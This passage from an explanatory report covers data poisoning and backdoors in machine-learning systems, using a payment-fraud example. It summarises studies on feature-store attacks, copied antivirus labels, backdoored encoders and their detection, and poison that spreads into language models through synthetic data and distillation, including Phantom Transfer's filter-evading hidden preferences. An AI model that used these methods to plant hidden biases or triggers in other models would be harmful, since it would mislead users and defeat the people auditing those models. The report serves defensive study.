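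When a check finds a problem, the team still has to find out where it entered, because a model that receives bad input can look as faulty as the one that produced it. Yu and colleagues disabled one agent at a time and tried to identify it. Picking the agent whose behaviour had changed most was right in 43% of cases. Subtracting the change each agent had inherited from earlier ones raised this to 77% and cut the false alarm rate from 23% to 5%. In a related test, restoring the instructions of only the agent this method selected raised accuracy from 17% to 31%, close to the intact system's 32%. The researchers introduced these faults themselves, and an attacker who knew the method might be able to hide the source.

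The payment company could also send a small random share of its approved payments to reviewers, whatever their score. If it picks 5%, there is a 92% chance that a reviewer will see at least one of a thief's 50 fraudulent payments. No crafted input can change these odds, because the selection does not depend on any model. The reviewer still has to recognise the fraud, and the extra reviews cost money even when nobody is attacking.

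## Poisoning through feature stores, logs and labels

A crafted input misleads a model once, but it can also affect later versions of the model if its record becomes a training example. Deliberately influencing a model through its training data is data poisoning. The attacker may add examples or change the features or labels of existing ones.

Poisoning takes planning, because the attacker acts before the new model exists. Let $D$ be the honest training data, $P$ the poison, $\mathcal{P}$ the range of poison that the attacker is able to insert, $L$ the training loss and $A$ the attacker's measure of success. The attacker looks for

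$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} A\bigl(\hat\theta(P)\bigr), \qquad \text{where} \qquad \hat\theta(P) = \arg\min_{\theta} L(D \cup P, \theta).$$

The expression on the right is ordinary training, in which the company finds the parameters $\theta$ that best fit the mixed data. On the left, the attacker chooses the poison that leads to the model most useful to the attacker. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023) calls this a bilevel optimization problem, because one optimization sits inside another. For a simple model, the attacker can solve it by hand. Suppose the model is the average of 99 honest payments of €10, and the attacker may add one payment of up to €1,000. The best choice is the full €1,000, which raises the average to €19.90. For larger models, an attacker can train a copy, adjust the poison slightly and train again.

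Attacks differ in what $A$ measures. A backdoor is misbehaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input.

| Aim | What $A$ measures | Example at the payment company | Would a test on ordinary, correctly labelled payments reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrade the model | Error on all payments | The model blocks so many honest customers that the company switches it off | Usually |
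| Change chosen cases | Error on a few payments | The model approves payments from one thief's phones | Rarely |
| Plant a backdoor | Error on inputs with the trigger | The model approves any order whose text contains a certain phrase | Only if the trigger happens to be in the test |

### Write access to the feature store

Bitton and colleagues extended MulVAL, a program that searches a description of a computer network for ways to attack it. The program draws an attack graph, which shows the steps an attacker could take and the conditions each step requires. MulVAL already handled software flaws and network connections. The extension adds facts such as which data a model trains on, so the graph can show how a break-in could affect a model's decisions.

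They demonstrated it on an invented network with a public web server, a feature store and a model that a training server rebuilds every hour. The program found this path:

1. The web server has a software flaw that lets an attacker on the internet take control of it.
2. The firewall lets the web server connect to the feature store.
3. The store is open to SQL injection, an attack in which a database runs an attacker's input as a command. The attacker uses this to change stored features.
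4. The next hourly training run learns from those features, and the new model goes live without a trial on a small share of traffic.

The risk score of a path is its impact multiplied by the success probability of each attack along it. This path scores $0.66 \times 0.71 \times 0.61 \times 0.35 \approx 0.10$. Sending crafted inputs directly to the model scores $0.33 \times 0.61 \approx 0.20$, so under this method the company should deal with crafted inputs first. The probabilities come from three-level severity ratings, and Bitton and colleagues did not carry out the attack.

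The ranking could easily change in a system of connected models, because the demonstration had only one. If three models read the poisoned feature and each suffered the same impact, the path's total score would be 0.30. The graph also covers only two attack techniques and omits the shorter route of altering the values that the live service reads. On the same ratings, the probability that both break-ins needed for this route succeed would be $0.71 \times 0.61 \approx 0.43$.

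At the payment company, this route also poisons training, because the live service logs the false value for the next training run. Every other model that reads the feature receives the false value too.

An attacker can also make a feature less informative for everybody. Suppose a training set has 1,000 fraudulent and 100,000 legitimate payments, and 800 of the fraudulent ones and 2,000 of the legitimate ones came from phones with a high device score. The fraud rate is 28.6% among high-scoring phones and 0.2% among the rest, a ratio of about 140. If the attacker lowers the stored score from 0.8 to 0.1 for 400 of these fraudulent payments, the fraud rates become 16.7% and 0.6%, a ratio of about 27. A model trained on these records will rely less on the device score, which helps every thief with a high-scoring phone, including those whose records the attacker didn't change. Yet only 0.4% of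 the values have changed, all of them are still valid, and the average score has fallen by less than 0.003.

### Poisoning automatic feature selection

Some pipelines choose their own features. If poison causes the payment company's pipeline to drop the device score, thieves no longer need clean phones.

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, studied this with detectors of malicious PDF files. One of their methods, LASSO, fits a linear model with weights $w$ and a constant $b$ by minimising

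$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(w \cdot x_i + b - y_i\bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|.$$

The first term measures error on the training examples. The second penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero, which removes the corresponding features from the model. A larger $\lambda$ removes more features. Ridge regression penalises squared weights instead, which shrinks the weights but seldom sets any to zero, and the elastic net combines the two penalties.

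Each feature was the number of times one of 114 keywords appeared in a file's structure. The researchers trained on 300 files, tested on 5,000 others and averaged the results of five random draws. They then added poison files, adjusting each one step by step to increase the model's error. When poison made up 20% of the training set (75 added files), LASSO's error rate rose from about 2% to about 20%. The other two methods did slightly better. Copying random files and giving them the wrong label did far less damage.

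Disrupting the choice of features took much less poison. When poison made up less than 5% of the training set, or at most 15 files, LASSO's selection was hardly more similar to its original one than a random selection would be. Two random selections of 30 keywords out of 114 have about eight in common. Ridge regression was the most robust, probably because it spreads weight across many features, so each example has less influence on any one of them.

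Xiao and colleagues showed that poisoned training data can scramble which features a model uses. They concluded that attackers can completely control the selection, but they did not test whether an attacker could steer it toward particular features. Their training sets were also tiny by current standards.

*On the Adversarial Robustness of LASSO Based Feature Selection* (2020) confirmed the weakness, finding LASSO and two variants that select features in groups "very vulnerable", and left defences to future research. Xiao and colleagues had found that an attacker with 300 similar files did about as well as one who knew the real training set. But *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (Deng, Garg and colleagues, 2020) proved that, for LASSO on certain normally distributed data, an attacker who knows the distribution but not the actual records is strictly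 weaker than one who knows both. On some datasets, even an attacker who had seen 20% of the records did little better than one who had seen none. The two results are compatible because Xiao and colleagues measured error and changes to the whole selection, while Deng and colleagues studied whether an attacker could change the selection of individual features. Keeping training data secret may therefore protect a particular feature without protecting the model's overall accuracy.

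Using more features is not a complete answer either. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) derives conditions under which an attacker can arbitrarily manipulate a model of dimension $d$, given $H$ honest and $P$ poisoned examples. The required $d$ grows in proportion to $(H/P)^2$, so if a model has 100 times as many dimensions, an attacker may need only a tenth as many poisoned examples per honest example. Embeddings add many dimensions at once, so using the text encoder may make the payment-risk model easier to poison, even if the encoder itself is sound.

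*Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* found that fixing the penalty strength $\lambda$ in advance can make a poisoned model perform worse, and that such penalties help to stabilise complex models such as deep neural networks. But if the pipeline tunes $\lambda$ on data that an attacker can influence, the attacker can target the tuning as well.

### Copied labels in the antivirus industry

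Companies often take labels from outsiders. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that learns from its users' decisions, so anyone with an email account can supply training data. Antivirus companies label files as malicious or clean and can see each other's labels through VirusTotal, a website that scans uploaded files with many companies' products.

Kaspersky's *On the way to better testing* describes two tests of what happens when one of these labels is wrong. In the first, a German computer magazine created a harmless file and asked Kaspersky to label it malicious. Some months after the magazine uploaded the file to VirusTotal, more than 20 products were flagging it. Kaspersky then created 20 harmless files, labelled ten of them malicious and uploaded all 20 repeatedly. After ten days, products from up to 14 other companies were flagging the ten files. Kaspersky presented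 the result to journalists in January 2010.

Kaspersky's evidence of copying was weaker than some of the press coverage suggested. Reuters wrote in August 2015 that the 14 companies had "blindly followed Kaspersky's lead". But ESET's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) pointed out that several of them had flagged only one or two files, and that one company's scanner had only called the files suspicious. Kaspersky attributed some of the detections to aggressive heuristics, which are general rules for spotting malware. It published no figures for the ten files it had left unlabelled, which would have shown how many false alarms occur when there is nothing to copy.

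A false label may also have affected files nobody had submitted. ESET cited a report that at least two products later flagged a trivial program built with the same compiler and settings as the test files. This suggested that some detection rules were matching on the compiler.

The Russian antivirus company Dr.Web ran a similar test without falsely labeling any files itself. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that Dr.Web had sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and explained that they were harmless. Seven products flagged them at first, and half of all products did a week later. This account is Sharov's recollection of a test more than three years earlier.

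Kaspersky blamed the way magazines tested antivirus products. Testers could not examine hundreds of thousands of files by hand, so they treated many as malicious because several products had flagged them. A company that refused to copy a false alarm then appeared to have missed malware. Kaspersky's *Cascading false positives*, a joint statement by analysts from Kaspersky and ESET, says that false alarms spread from one company to another and can seriously bias such tests.

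Agreement between products can also come from shared components. In AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test September 2025* (2025), Bitdefender, Total Defense, VIPRE and G Data all wrongly flagged the same seven clean programs under identical detection names. AV-Comparatives, an independent testing laboratory, notes that companies license detection engines to each other, which would explain the overlap. Treating the four products as separate votes would then count the same engine four times.

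Some companies defend a false alarm by saying that other products flag the same file. AV-Comparatives wrote in 2025 that it was seeing more of this copying, and repeated the complaint the next year (AV-Comparatives, 2026).

### A feedback loop over three rounds

The payment company labels a payment as legitimate if it is not disputed within 60 days. If a cardholder overlooks a small fraudulent charge, the next model learns to treat similar payments as safe. That model approves more of them, and their records can lead to the same mistake in the model after it.

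The following example makes four assumptions about one type of small payment:

- The model's risk score for this type is the share of past records labelled "fraud".
- The training set starts with 1,000 correctly labelled records, of which 600 are fraudulent, and no record leaves it.
- A thief makes 500 such payments with stolen cards on the first day of each round, and nobody else makes any. The next round begins 60 days later, when all the labels are in.
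- Human reviewers approve 80% of the payments they see, and cardholders overlook 80% of the payments that go through.

In the first round, the 500 payments score 0.60, so they go to reviewers, who approve 400 and reject 100. Cardholders dispute 80 of the approved payments and overlook the other 320. The company therefore adds 320 "legitimate" and 180 "fraud" labels to the training set, although all 500 payments were fraudulent.

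| Round | Score at the start | Response | New "legitimate" labels | New "fraud" labels | Score after retraining | Score if all labels were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | Review | 320 | 180 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.52 | Review | 320 | 180 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.48 | Approve | 400 | 100 | 0.42 | 0.84 |

By the third round, the company approves every payment automatically because each fraud has made the next one look safer. The thief has done this without accessing a company computer. Retraining every day does not speed up the attack, because each false "legitimate" label takes 60 days to arrive.

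The loop depends on how many charges cardholders overlook. Let $q$ be the share of approved payments that they dispute. While reviewers are still checking the payments, the share of new records labelled "fraud" is $0.2 + 0.8q$. With $q = 0.2$ this share is 0.36, which is below the current score and pulls it down. With $q = 0.5$ it is 0.60, and the score does not change. If cardholders dispute more than half of the payments, the score rises, which works against the thief.

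An attacker can also use the company's labels against honest customers. A dishonest shop owner could send a rival's shop many payments that the model is sure to block. Since the company labels blocked payments "fraud", the next model trained on those labels might flag the rival's real customers as suspicious.

### How common poisoning is

The best-documented case is an attack on Microsoft's antivirus system in March 2013. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013) is Microsoft's own account. On 6 March, the system took in hundreds of harmless files to which somebody had added fragments of antivirus companies' detection patterns. The next day, Microsoft's product wrongly flagged installation software for a Brother printer, an Epson service and a utility program. The errors affected hundreds of thousands of customers, and Microsoft corrected them within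 eight hours.

*Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013) explains that the sender had submitted about 300 such files to VirusTotal through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Microsoft's automation mistook them for disguised malware and wrote a detection rule that matched their harmless code. About 2,000 junk files followed from late April. Two crafted files reached the collection that the testing company AV-Test used to judge antivirus products. The case shows poisoned data corrupting an automated labelling system, although neither account says that a machine-learning model produced the faulty rule.

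Microsoft also searched three months of records for signs that anyone had exploited the same weaknesses against a particular victim. It found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive.

Other companies reported similar attacks. Kaspersky (2015) said that bad files from an unknown source had caused it to raise false alarms in 2012. AVG's former technology chief told Reuters that waves of such files had arrived about four times a year for roughly four years, ending in early 2013. Two anonymous former Kaspersky employees accused the company of deliberately causing false alarms at rivals. Kaspersky denied this, and Reuters had no evidence linking the company to the attack on Microsoft.

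Surveys suggest that poisoning worries companies more often than it harms them. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. Of these, 17.3% said somebody had circumvented one of their AI systems. When asked for details, many described data breaches or ordinary security problems, or gave no usable answer. Only two described poisoning. One answer was vague, and the other concerned workers at a partner company who felt threatened by automation and delayed or sabotaged the labelling of training data. Seven people, however, named poisoning as their most pressing security challenge.

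Two cases in 139 are not a reliable estimate of how often companies' models are poisoned. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and online communities, and several participants could work for the same company. People may also fail to recognise poisoning, because a poisoned model can look like one that is performing badly for other reasons. They may also mistake an ordinary fault for poisoning. One participant described a new model made worse by too many examples of one malware family, which resembled an attack but was caused by a badly configured filter.

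None of these confirmed cases involves payment fraud. The antivirus cases still matter to the payment company because both industries retrain or update quickly, using data that their opponents help supply.

### Defences and what they miss

**Holding back new data** gives people time to notice a problem before a model is trained on it. Poisoned files caused false alarms in Microsoft's system within a day, so even a short delay combined with a check might have prevented the damage. But a delay only helps if someone discovers the problem before it ends. In the three-round example, the company already waits 60 days, and the overlooked charges are still labeled legitimate. A longer delay would also keep the latest kinds of fraud out of the model's training data.

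The company can instead train on new data immediately but test each new model on a small share of payments. The specialists Bitton and colleagues consulted considered attacks much harder when a company runs such trials. Like a staged release of data, a trial shows obvious damage quickly, but it would not reveal a backdoor whose trigger the attacker has not yet used.

**A limit on each source's influence** prevents one customer from supplying too much of the training set. Suppose the thief in the three-round example uses ten phones, and the company trains on at most five payments per phone in each round, so only 50 of the 500 payments count. If these have the same mix of labels as the rest, the score after three rounds is 0.57 instead of 0.42, and the payments still go to reviewers. With 100 phones, the limit would have no effect. The limit also fails when sources that appear separate share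 a component, as the four antivirus products did.

Companies can also limit the values within a record. Xiao and colleagues counted each keyword at most 20 times so that a single file stuffed with keywords could not have an unlimited influence on training. *The poison of dimensionality* suggests that such limits do not rule out manipulation when a model has enough dimensions.

**A trusted reference set** contains cases with independently checked labels. A company can test each new model on it, and *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) lists methods that also use small trusted datasets to guide training. The payment company could build one by asking cardholders about a random 5% of approved payments. In the first round of the example, this sample would include about 20 of the thief's 400 approved payments, and the company would learn that all 20 were fraudulent. Correcting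 those labels alone would raise the score only from 0.52 to 0.53, but the team would have reason to distrust every "legitimate" label on payments of this type.

Reference sets can easily miss attacks on rare cases. If one ordinary payment in 100,000 contains a backdoor's trigger, a random set of 10,000 payments has only about a 10% chance of including such a payment. The set must also stay separate from data attackers can reach. AV-Test's collection was meant to be a standard for judging antivirus products, but it included crafted files that companies had passed along.

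Other defences look for unusual training examples, for instance by grouping similar examples and removing any that fit no group. This works best when the poisoned examples look clearly different from the rest. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) reports attacks that get past defences for models that predict numbers, such as risk scores. The thief's payments in the example would be hard to filter out, because they are real payments of a familiar type and only their labels are wrong.

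Stricter access rules and signed data can stop an intruder from altering the feature store, but customers will still supply training records. The company can at least record where each label came from. A chargeback is much stronger evidence than 60 days without a complaint, and a block by the company's own model is not independent evidence. Microsoft made a similar change after the 2013 attack, when its automation stopped counting other products' detections, on their own, as evidence that a file was malware. The payments team could give less weight to labels based on a lack of complaints and leave out those based only on its own model's blocks. The model would then have fewer examples of the fraud it already catches, so the team would need to send a small random share of the payments it would otherwise block to human reviewers.

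## How compromise passes from one model to the models built on it

A company can keep its own training data free of poison and still deploy a compromised model, because part of what a model learns comes from other models. The payment-risk model takes embeddings from the vendor's encoder as input, so a backdoor in the encoder can create one in the payment-risk model. Other models are trained on synthetic data, which is generated by a model, and can pick up whatever an attacker planted in that model.

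### Backdoors in shared encoders

*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) demonstrated the first route with image encoders. The attacker is either a dishonest provider or an outsider who takes a sound encoder, alters its weights and republishes it. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as a white square in the corner of a picture, and a target class, such as trucks. A customer then trains a classifier on the encoder's embeddings, using clean, correctly labelled pictures that the attacker has never seen.

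Let $f$ be the original encoder and $f'$ the altered one. Let $x$ be any ordinary picture, $x \oplus e$ the same picture with the trigger, and $r$ a picture of a truck. In the altered encoder, roughly,

$$f'(x) \approx f(x), \qquad f'(r) \approx f(r), \qquad f'(x \oplus e) \approx f'(r).$$

Ordinary pictures keep their embeddings, so the customer's classifier is as accurate on them as it would have been with the original encoder, and testing on them reveals no problem. But every picture with the trigger now gets nearly the same embedding as a picture of a truck. The classifier has learned from clean data to label such embeddings "truck", so it gives that label to a picture of a cat with a white square.

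In the main experiment, the encoder was trained on one collection of small photographs and the classifier on another, each with ten classes. The classifier labelled 99.73% of pictures with the trigger as trucks, compared with 10.38% when the encoder had no backdoor. Its accuracy on clean pictures was 76.18% with the backdoor and 76.14% without it. Across six combinations of datasets, the attack succeeded at least 95% of the time. In two of them, the success rate overstates the backdoor's effect. These used photographs of house numbers, and the target was the most common digit, which the classifier chose for 38% and 46% of the triggered pictures even when the encoder had no backdoor.

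The attack's one weak point is the choice of $r$. When each of two other truck pictures was used alone, the success rate fell to 11.64% and 0.23%. The attack works only if the customer's classifier recognises the attacker's picture as a truck, and the attacker cannot check this because the classifier does not exist yet. However, using all three pictures together brought the success rate back to 99.24%.

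A text encoder could fail in the same way. If a certain phrase moved an order's embedding among those of harmless orders, the payment-risk model would lower its score for any order containing the phrase, even though the payments team had trained it on clean records.

The attacker may not need to modify the encoder's weights directly. *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* (Han, Song et al., 2024) cites an experiment by Carlini and Terzis in which 300 poisoned images in a training set of three million were enough to plant a backdoor. Later attacks are harder to detect. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) lists triggers that people cannot notice in a picture, and attacks designed to make the embeddings of triggered pictures resemble those of ordinary ones.

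### Finding the backdoor

*Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) shows why a customer who scans the finished classifier often fails to find the backdoor. The researchers trained three classifiers on one backdoored encoder, whose target was a picture of the digit one. In Neural Cleanse, an existing scanner, a score above 2 is a sign of a backdoor.

| Classifier built on the same encoder | Does it have the target class? | Scanner's score |
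|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Yes | 2.18 |
| Everyday objects | No | 1.23 |
| Traffic signs | No | 1.49 |

The scanner looks for a class that a small pattern can make the classifier predict, and only the first classifier had the attacker's chosen class. A company that scanned only its traffic-sign classifier would judge the encoder safe and might then use it to classify house numbers. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) likewise concludes that encoders need their own scans.

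Feng and colleagues therefore built DECREE, which examines the encoder directly. The attack makes the encoder produce nearly the same embedding for every picture that contains the trigger, and DECREE looks for this effect. The researchers added the trigger to a varied set of pictures and measured the average similarity of the embeddings, where 1 means that they all point in the same direction. It was 0.29 for a clean encoder and 0.99 for a backdoored one. DECREE isn't given the trigger, so it searches for the smallest pattern that makes all embeddings nearly alike. A small patch is enough in a backdoored encoder, but in a clean one the pattern has to cover much of the picture. A scan took 15 to 20 seconds.

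On 444 encoders, 333 of them backdoored, DECREE was right 97.7 to 99.1% of the time, depending on the attacker's target. The test favoured it somewhat, because the researchers left out image-targeted backdoors that worked less than 99% of the time. An attack they designed to evade DECREE escaped detection, but its success rate fell from 99.9% to 69.9%. That drop would matter little to a thief who can try again. Feng and colleagues also report that DECREE may miss triggers spread across the whole picture. It does not handle text triggers, because its search adjusts pixels gradually and words cannot be changed that way, so the payment company could not use it on the vendor's text encoder.

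Another approach is to accept that the encoder may have a backdoor and watch for inputs that activate it. *DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024) trains a second network to redraw each picture from its embedding and a few small patches of the original. If a cat with a trigger has the embedding of an aeroplane, the redrawn picture will not look like the cat, so DeDe flags it. DeDe caught 93.1% of triggered pictures in the BadEncoder attack and wrongly flagged 6.9% of clean ones. Removing the flagged pictures cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 1.3%. DeDe also caught 97.6% of triggered pictures in the DRUPE attack, which evades DECREE. Against BadCLIP, which uses a subtler trigger, it caught 85.0% with 14.9% false alarms, and the attack still succeeded 30.5% of the time.

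Half of the pictures in that test had triggers, whereas in live use almost none would. If 10 of 10,010 inputs had a trigger, a detector with DeDe's error rates would catch about nine of them and flag 690 clean ones, so only about one alarm in 75 would be real. False alarms are much less of a problem when scanning the encoder, because the scan runs once per version and not on every request.

DeDe also needs a set of pictures to train its second network. *BackdoorIDS* (March 2026) needs only the encoder and the input under test, and reports better results than earlier detectors across several attacks and types of encoder. The newest attack, *Poison-then-Hide* (November 2026), plants a backdoor that fine-tuning activates in a vision encoder. Many customers fine-tune a downloaded encoder, which means training it further on new data. A scan at download may miss such a backdoor, so customers should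 scan the encoder again after fine-tuning.

### Repairing the encoder

A backdoor does nothing on clean inputs, so a company can try to copy the encoder's useful behaviour without the backdoor. It trains a new encoder, starting from random weights, to reproduce the suspect encoder's outputs on clean pictures. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation.

In *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders*, Han, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that a new encoder trained only to reproduce a backdoored encoder's embeddings inherited much of the backdoor, with an attack success rate of 69.04%. Their method, MIMIC, also compares which parts of a picture the two encoders respond to at each layer, and gives most weight to the layers that carry the most information about the final embedding. The table shows averages over six combinations of datasets under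 the BadEncoder attack. Each repair used 2,000 clean pictures, 4% as many as in the encoder's original training set.

| Repair | Attack success | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.67% | 76.30% |
| Fine-tuning | 17.54% | 68.17% |
| Removing suspicious neurons | 20.99% | 69.64% |
| MEDIC, an earlier copying method | 13.95% | 65.79% |
| MIMIC | 8.14% | 76.77% |

The remaining 8.14% may not come from the backdoor, because even a clean classifier with ten classes puts some triggered pictures in the target class by mistake (10.38% in the BadEncoder baseline). MIMIC still reduced attack success when a quarter of the supposedly clean pictures were poisoned. More conventional forms of distillation did less well. In the study by Han, Song and colleagues, these methods cut average attack success from 80.87% to 27.51% and lowered accuracy by 6.35%.

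Plain fine-tuning did surprisingly well, despite frequent warnings that backdoors survive it. It removed most of the attack's effect but lowered accuracy by about eight points, which a fraud team would notice. All these repairs were tested on small image encoders. To try one, the payment company would need clean text similar to the vendor's training data, which the vendor may not share. It would then have to check that the payment-risk model still worked with the repaired embeddings, and repeat both the repair and the check after every update.

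### Poison in model-written training data

In the second route, a company asks a language model many questions and trains another model on the answers. Liang, Ye and colleagues tested whether poison in the first model reaches those answers in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025). They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on examples of which 2% were poisoned. Depending on the test, the attacker wanted the model to praise a named politician, misstate a mathematical constant, or refuse any request that contained a trigger. The researchers then collected the model's answers to general questions.

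Ordinary poison barely got through. The first model usually misbehaved when asked about the poisoned subject, but fewer than 0.5% of its answers to general questions contained the poison in all tests except one, where the share was 1.10%. (The paper's text puts the share below 0.1%, which is lower than several figures in its own tables.)

The poison failed to spread because hardly anyone asked about it. Liang and colleagues examined more than 4.3 million questions from public training sets and found that at most 0.24% of those in any set concerned the poisoned subjects. Let $q$ be the share of questions that touch the poison and $s$ the share of those on which the attack succeeds. Then

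$$\text{share of poisoned answers} \approx q \, s.$$

With $q = 0.0024$ and $s = 0.9$, about 0.2% of the answers are poisoned. Poisoning more of the first model's training data can raise $s$ but not $q$, because the attacker doesn't choose the questions. Liang and colleagues conclude that even an attacker who poisoned 40% of that data would gain nothing.

Their modified attack gets around this by placing the poison inside ordinary answers about other subjects, so it no longer depends on the question. Still only 2% of the first model's training data was poisoned, but Liang and colleagues report poison in as many as 70% of the generated answers, and a few entries in their tables reach 78 to 88%. The second model's training set is therefore far more heavily poisoned than the first's. They report that attacks on the second model became about as successful as attacks on the first.

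The tradeoff for the attacker is a weaker effect on the first model. In one test, the model refused 58% of triggered requests, down from 100%. Combining the old and new kinds of poison largely restored the effect.

An attack that spreads this widely should also be easy to spot. If 70% of the answers contain the same odd claim, a person who reads ten at random will almost certainly see it. With the best-disguised version of the attack, the claim still appeared in 14% of answers in one test, so reading 30 would give a 99% chance of seeing it at least once. The reader must also recognise the claim as odd, which is harder for a mild recommendation than for a wrong constant. An automatic filter on the first model's training data was less dependable. It looked for points where the text suddenly became harder for a language model to predict, and caught 87% of the poison inserted at random places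 but only 29% of the best-disguised poison. It also flagged 14% of clean examples.

### Bias that grows in distillation

Companies often distil a large language model, the teacher, into a small one, the student, that costs less to run. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker among the contractors who write example questions and answers for the teacher. This attacker adds a few biased examples once and has no further influence on either model. In one of the paper's examples, a model that summarises product reviews inserts a recommendation for an invented shop.

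The teacher's training set contained 25 poisoned examples, 0.25% of the total. On the chosen task, the teacher gave biased answers 69.4% of the time, and the student did so 76.9% of the time.

This result is compatible with Liang and colleagues' tests, in which ordinary poison failed. Here the student's training questions came from the task that the attacker had poisoned, so $q$ was close to 1 for that task and about 69% of the student's examples carried the bias. The bias also needed no trigger. When most examples carry a bias, a student that learns to give the most common kind of answer will tend to show the bias more often than the examples do, which may explain the increase.

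Chaudhari and colleagues also tested a bias meant to spread to as many tasks as possible. On tasks the student had not trained on, the bias appeared 6.0 to 29.2 times as often in the student as in the teacher (these figures are from the abstract; the introduction gives the lower one as 5.7). The student's rate cannot exceed 100%, so a factor of 29.2 means the teacher's rate was at most 3.4%. A company that tested the teacher would therefore have seen few biased answers and could have approved it as a source of training data.

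The researchers tried six kinds of bias, including phishing links and insecure code. Filters for unusual text, bias detectors and language models used as graders were all inadequate. A bias like the shop recommendation is hard to catch because each answer looks like ordinary advice on its own. If the payment company distilled a vendor's model into a small one that summarises cases for its reviewers, the summaries might speak slightly too well of certain shops, and nobody reading one summary at a time would notice. Comparing the average tone for each shop over thousands of cases would be more likely to reveal the bias.

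### Poison that survives data filters

Draganov, Dur and colleagues reported in *Phantom Transfer* (February 2026) that cleaning the training data did not work against one kind of poison. A teacher model with a hidden liking for a person, country or religion wrote short replies to everyday requests, such as converting a temperature. The replies did not mention what the teacher liked, but student models trained on them came to name it as their favourite.

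Researchers had seen a similar effect before, under the name subliminal learning, but it worked only when teacher and student started from the same base model. Phantom Transfer crossed between model families, for example from Google's Gemma 3 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The strength varied a great deal. When Gemma 3 wrote the data, the share of "name your favourite" questions on which the student gave the attacker's answer was:

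| Student | Ronald Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 12 billion parameters | 6% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen 3, 14 billion | 96% | 12% |

Students trained on clean data never gave these answers.

The poison survived all 11 defences applied to the data. In one, a language model was given the target and the method and removed every example it flagged. In another, a different model paraphrased every reply. Others looked for unusual word counts or for outliers among the text embeddings. Draganov and colleagues confirmed that word counts and the language-model filter stopped more conventional poison. A classifier trained on known poisoned examples sorted the data into five classes with only about 30% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing.

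Several conditions limit what an attacker could do with this method. In most of the experiments, every example in the student's training set came from the attacker's teacher. The effect depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number, so 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Taking data from several unrelated sources would therefore weaken the attack. The experiments mainly measured a stated preference, which is far from harmful action, although the same method could plant behaviour that appeared only after a password. Audits of the finished student, such as questioning it at length about its loyalties, sometimes revealed the attack, but less often when the behaviour depended on a password.

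Still, the result makes a clean filter report weaker evidence that the data is safe. If no single example looks wrong even to a judge who knows the attack, a company has to rely on knowing which model wrote the data and on testing the model trained on it.

### Whether later training removes poison

Most language models first learn to predict text from a very large collection, mostly web pages (pretraining), and then train on example requests and good answers (instruction tuning). If instruction tuning erased the effects of poisoned pretraining data, a company could tune a downloaded model on trusted data and worry much less about where the model came from.

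Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues measured this in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (July 2026). They estimated that an attacker who plants text in websites' public comment sections could affect 0.13% of the documents in a typical web collection, about twice Wikipedia's share of one such training set. They then pretrained models of five sizes on text in which up to 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned to favour one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, and tuned the models on clean instructions. The table shows how many percentage points more often a poisoned model preferred the favoured company than a clean model of the same size did, at the highest level of poisoning.

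| Parameters | After pretraining | After instruction tuning | Share of the effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Larger models absorbed about as much poison as small ones but kept less of it after tuning. The trend is not perfectly smooth, and at lower levels of poisoning the largest model kept somewhat more, about 18 to 21%. With only 20 test questions for each pair of companies, effects of one to three points are hard to distinguish from chance. Even so, the results differ greatly from those for the students in the distillation studies, and several differences between the experiments help explain why.

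The order of training probably matters most. Graf and colleagues trained on clean data last, whereas in the other studies the poisoned data belonged to the final stage and no later training corrected it. Graf and colleagues measured how well one model recovers from early poisoning, not whether poison passes from one model to another, so their results do not contradict the studies in which it did.

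How well a compromise lasts and spreads also depends on the attacker's aim. A general preference between two companies affects ordinary answers, and training on ordinary answers can weaken it. A backdoor depends on a trigger that later training data is unlikely to contain, so later training is unlikely to correct it. Graf and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which backdoors from pretraining survived fine-tuning and safety training. The trigger also makes a backdoor less likely to pass to a model trained on the first one's answers, because questions without the trigger do not bring out the backdoor. As a rough rule, biases spread between models more easily than backdoors do, but further training weakens them more easily. Liang and colleagues' modified attack and Phantom Transfer's passwords are exceptions, since both carried triggered behaviour into training data for another model.

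Larger models kept less of the poison in Graf and colleagues' experiment, but Phantom Transfer was more effective on larger students. Larger models may simply learn more from whatever data they are trained on last, which was clean in the first case and poisoned in the second, but neither study tested this explanation. Graf and colleagues' largest model had 1.3 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as some of the students in *Phantom Transfer*, so it would be risky to assume that the poison disappears entirely in production models.

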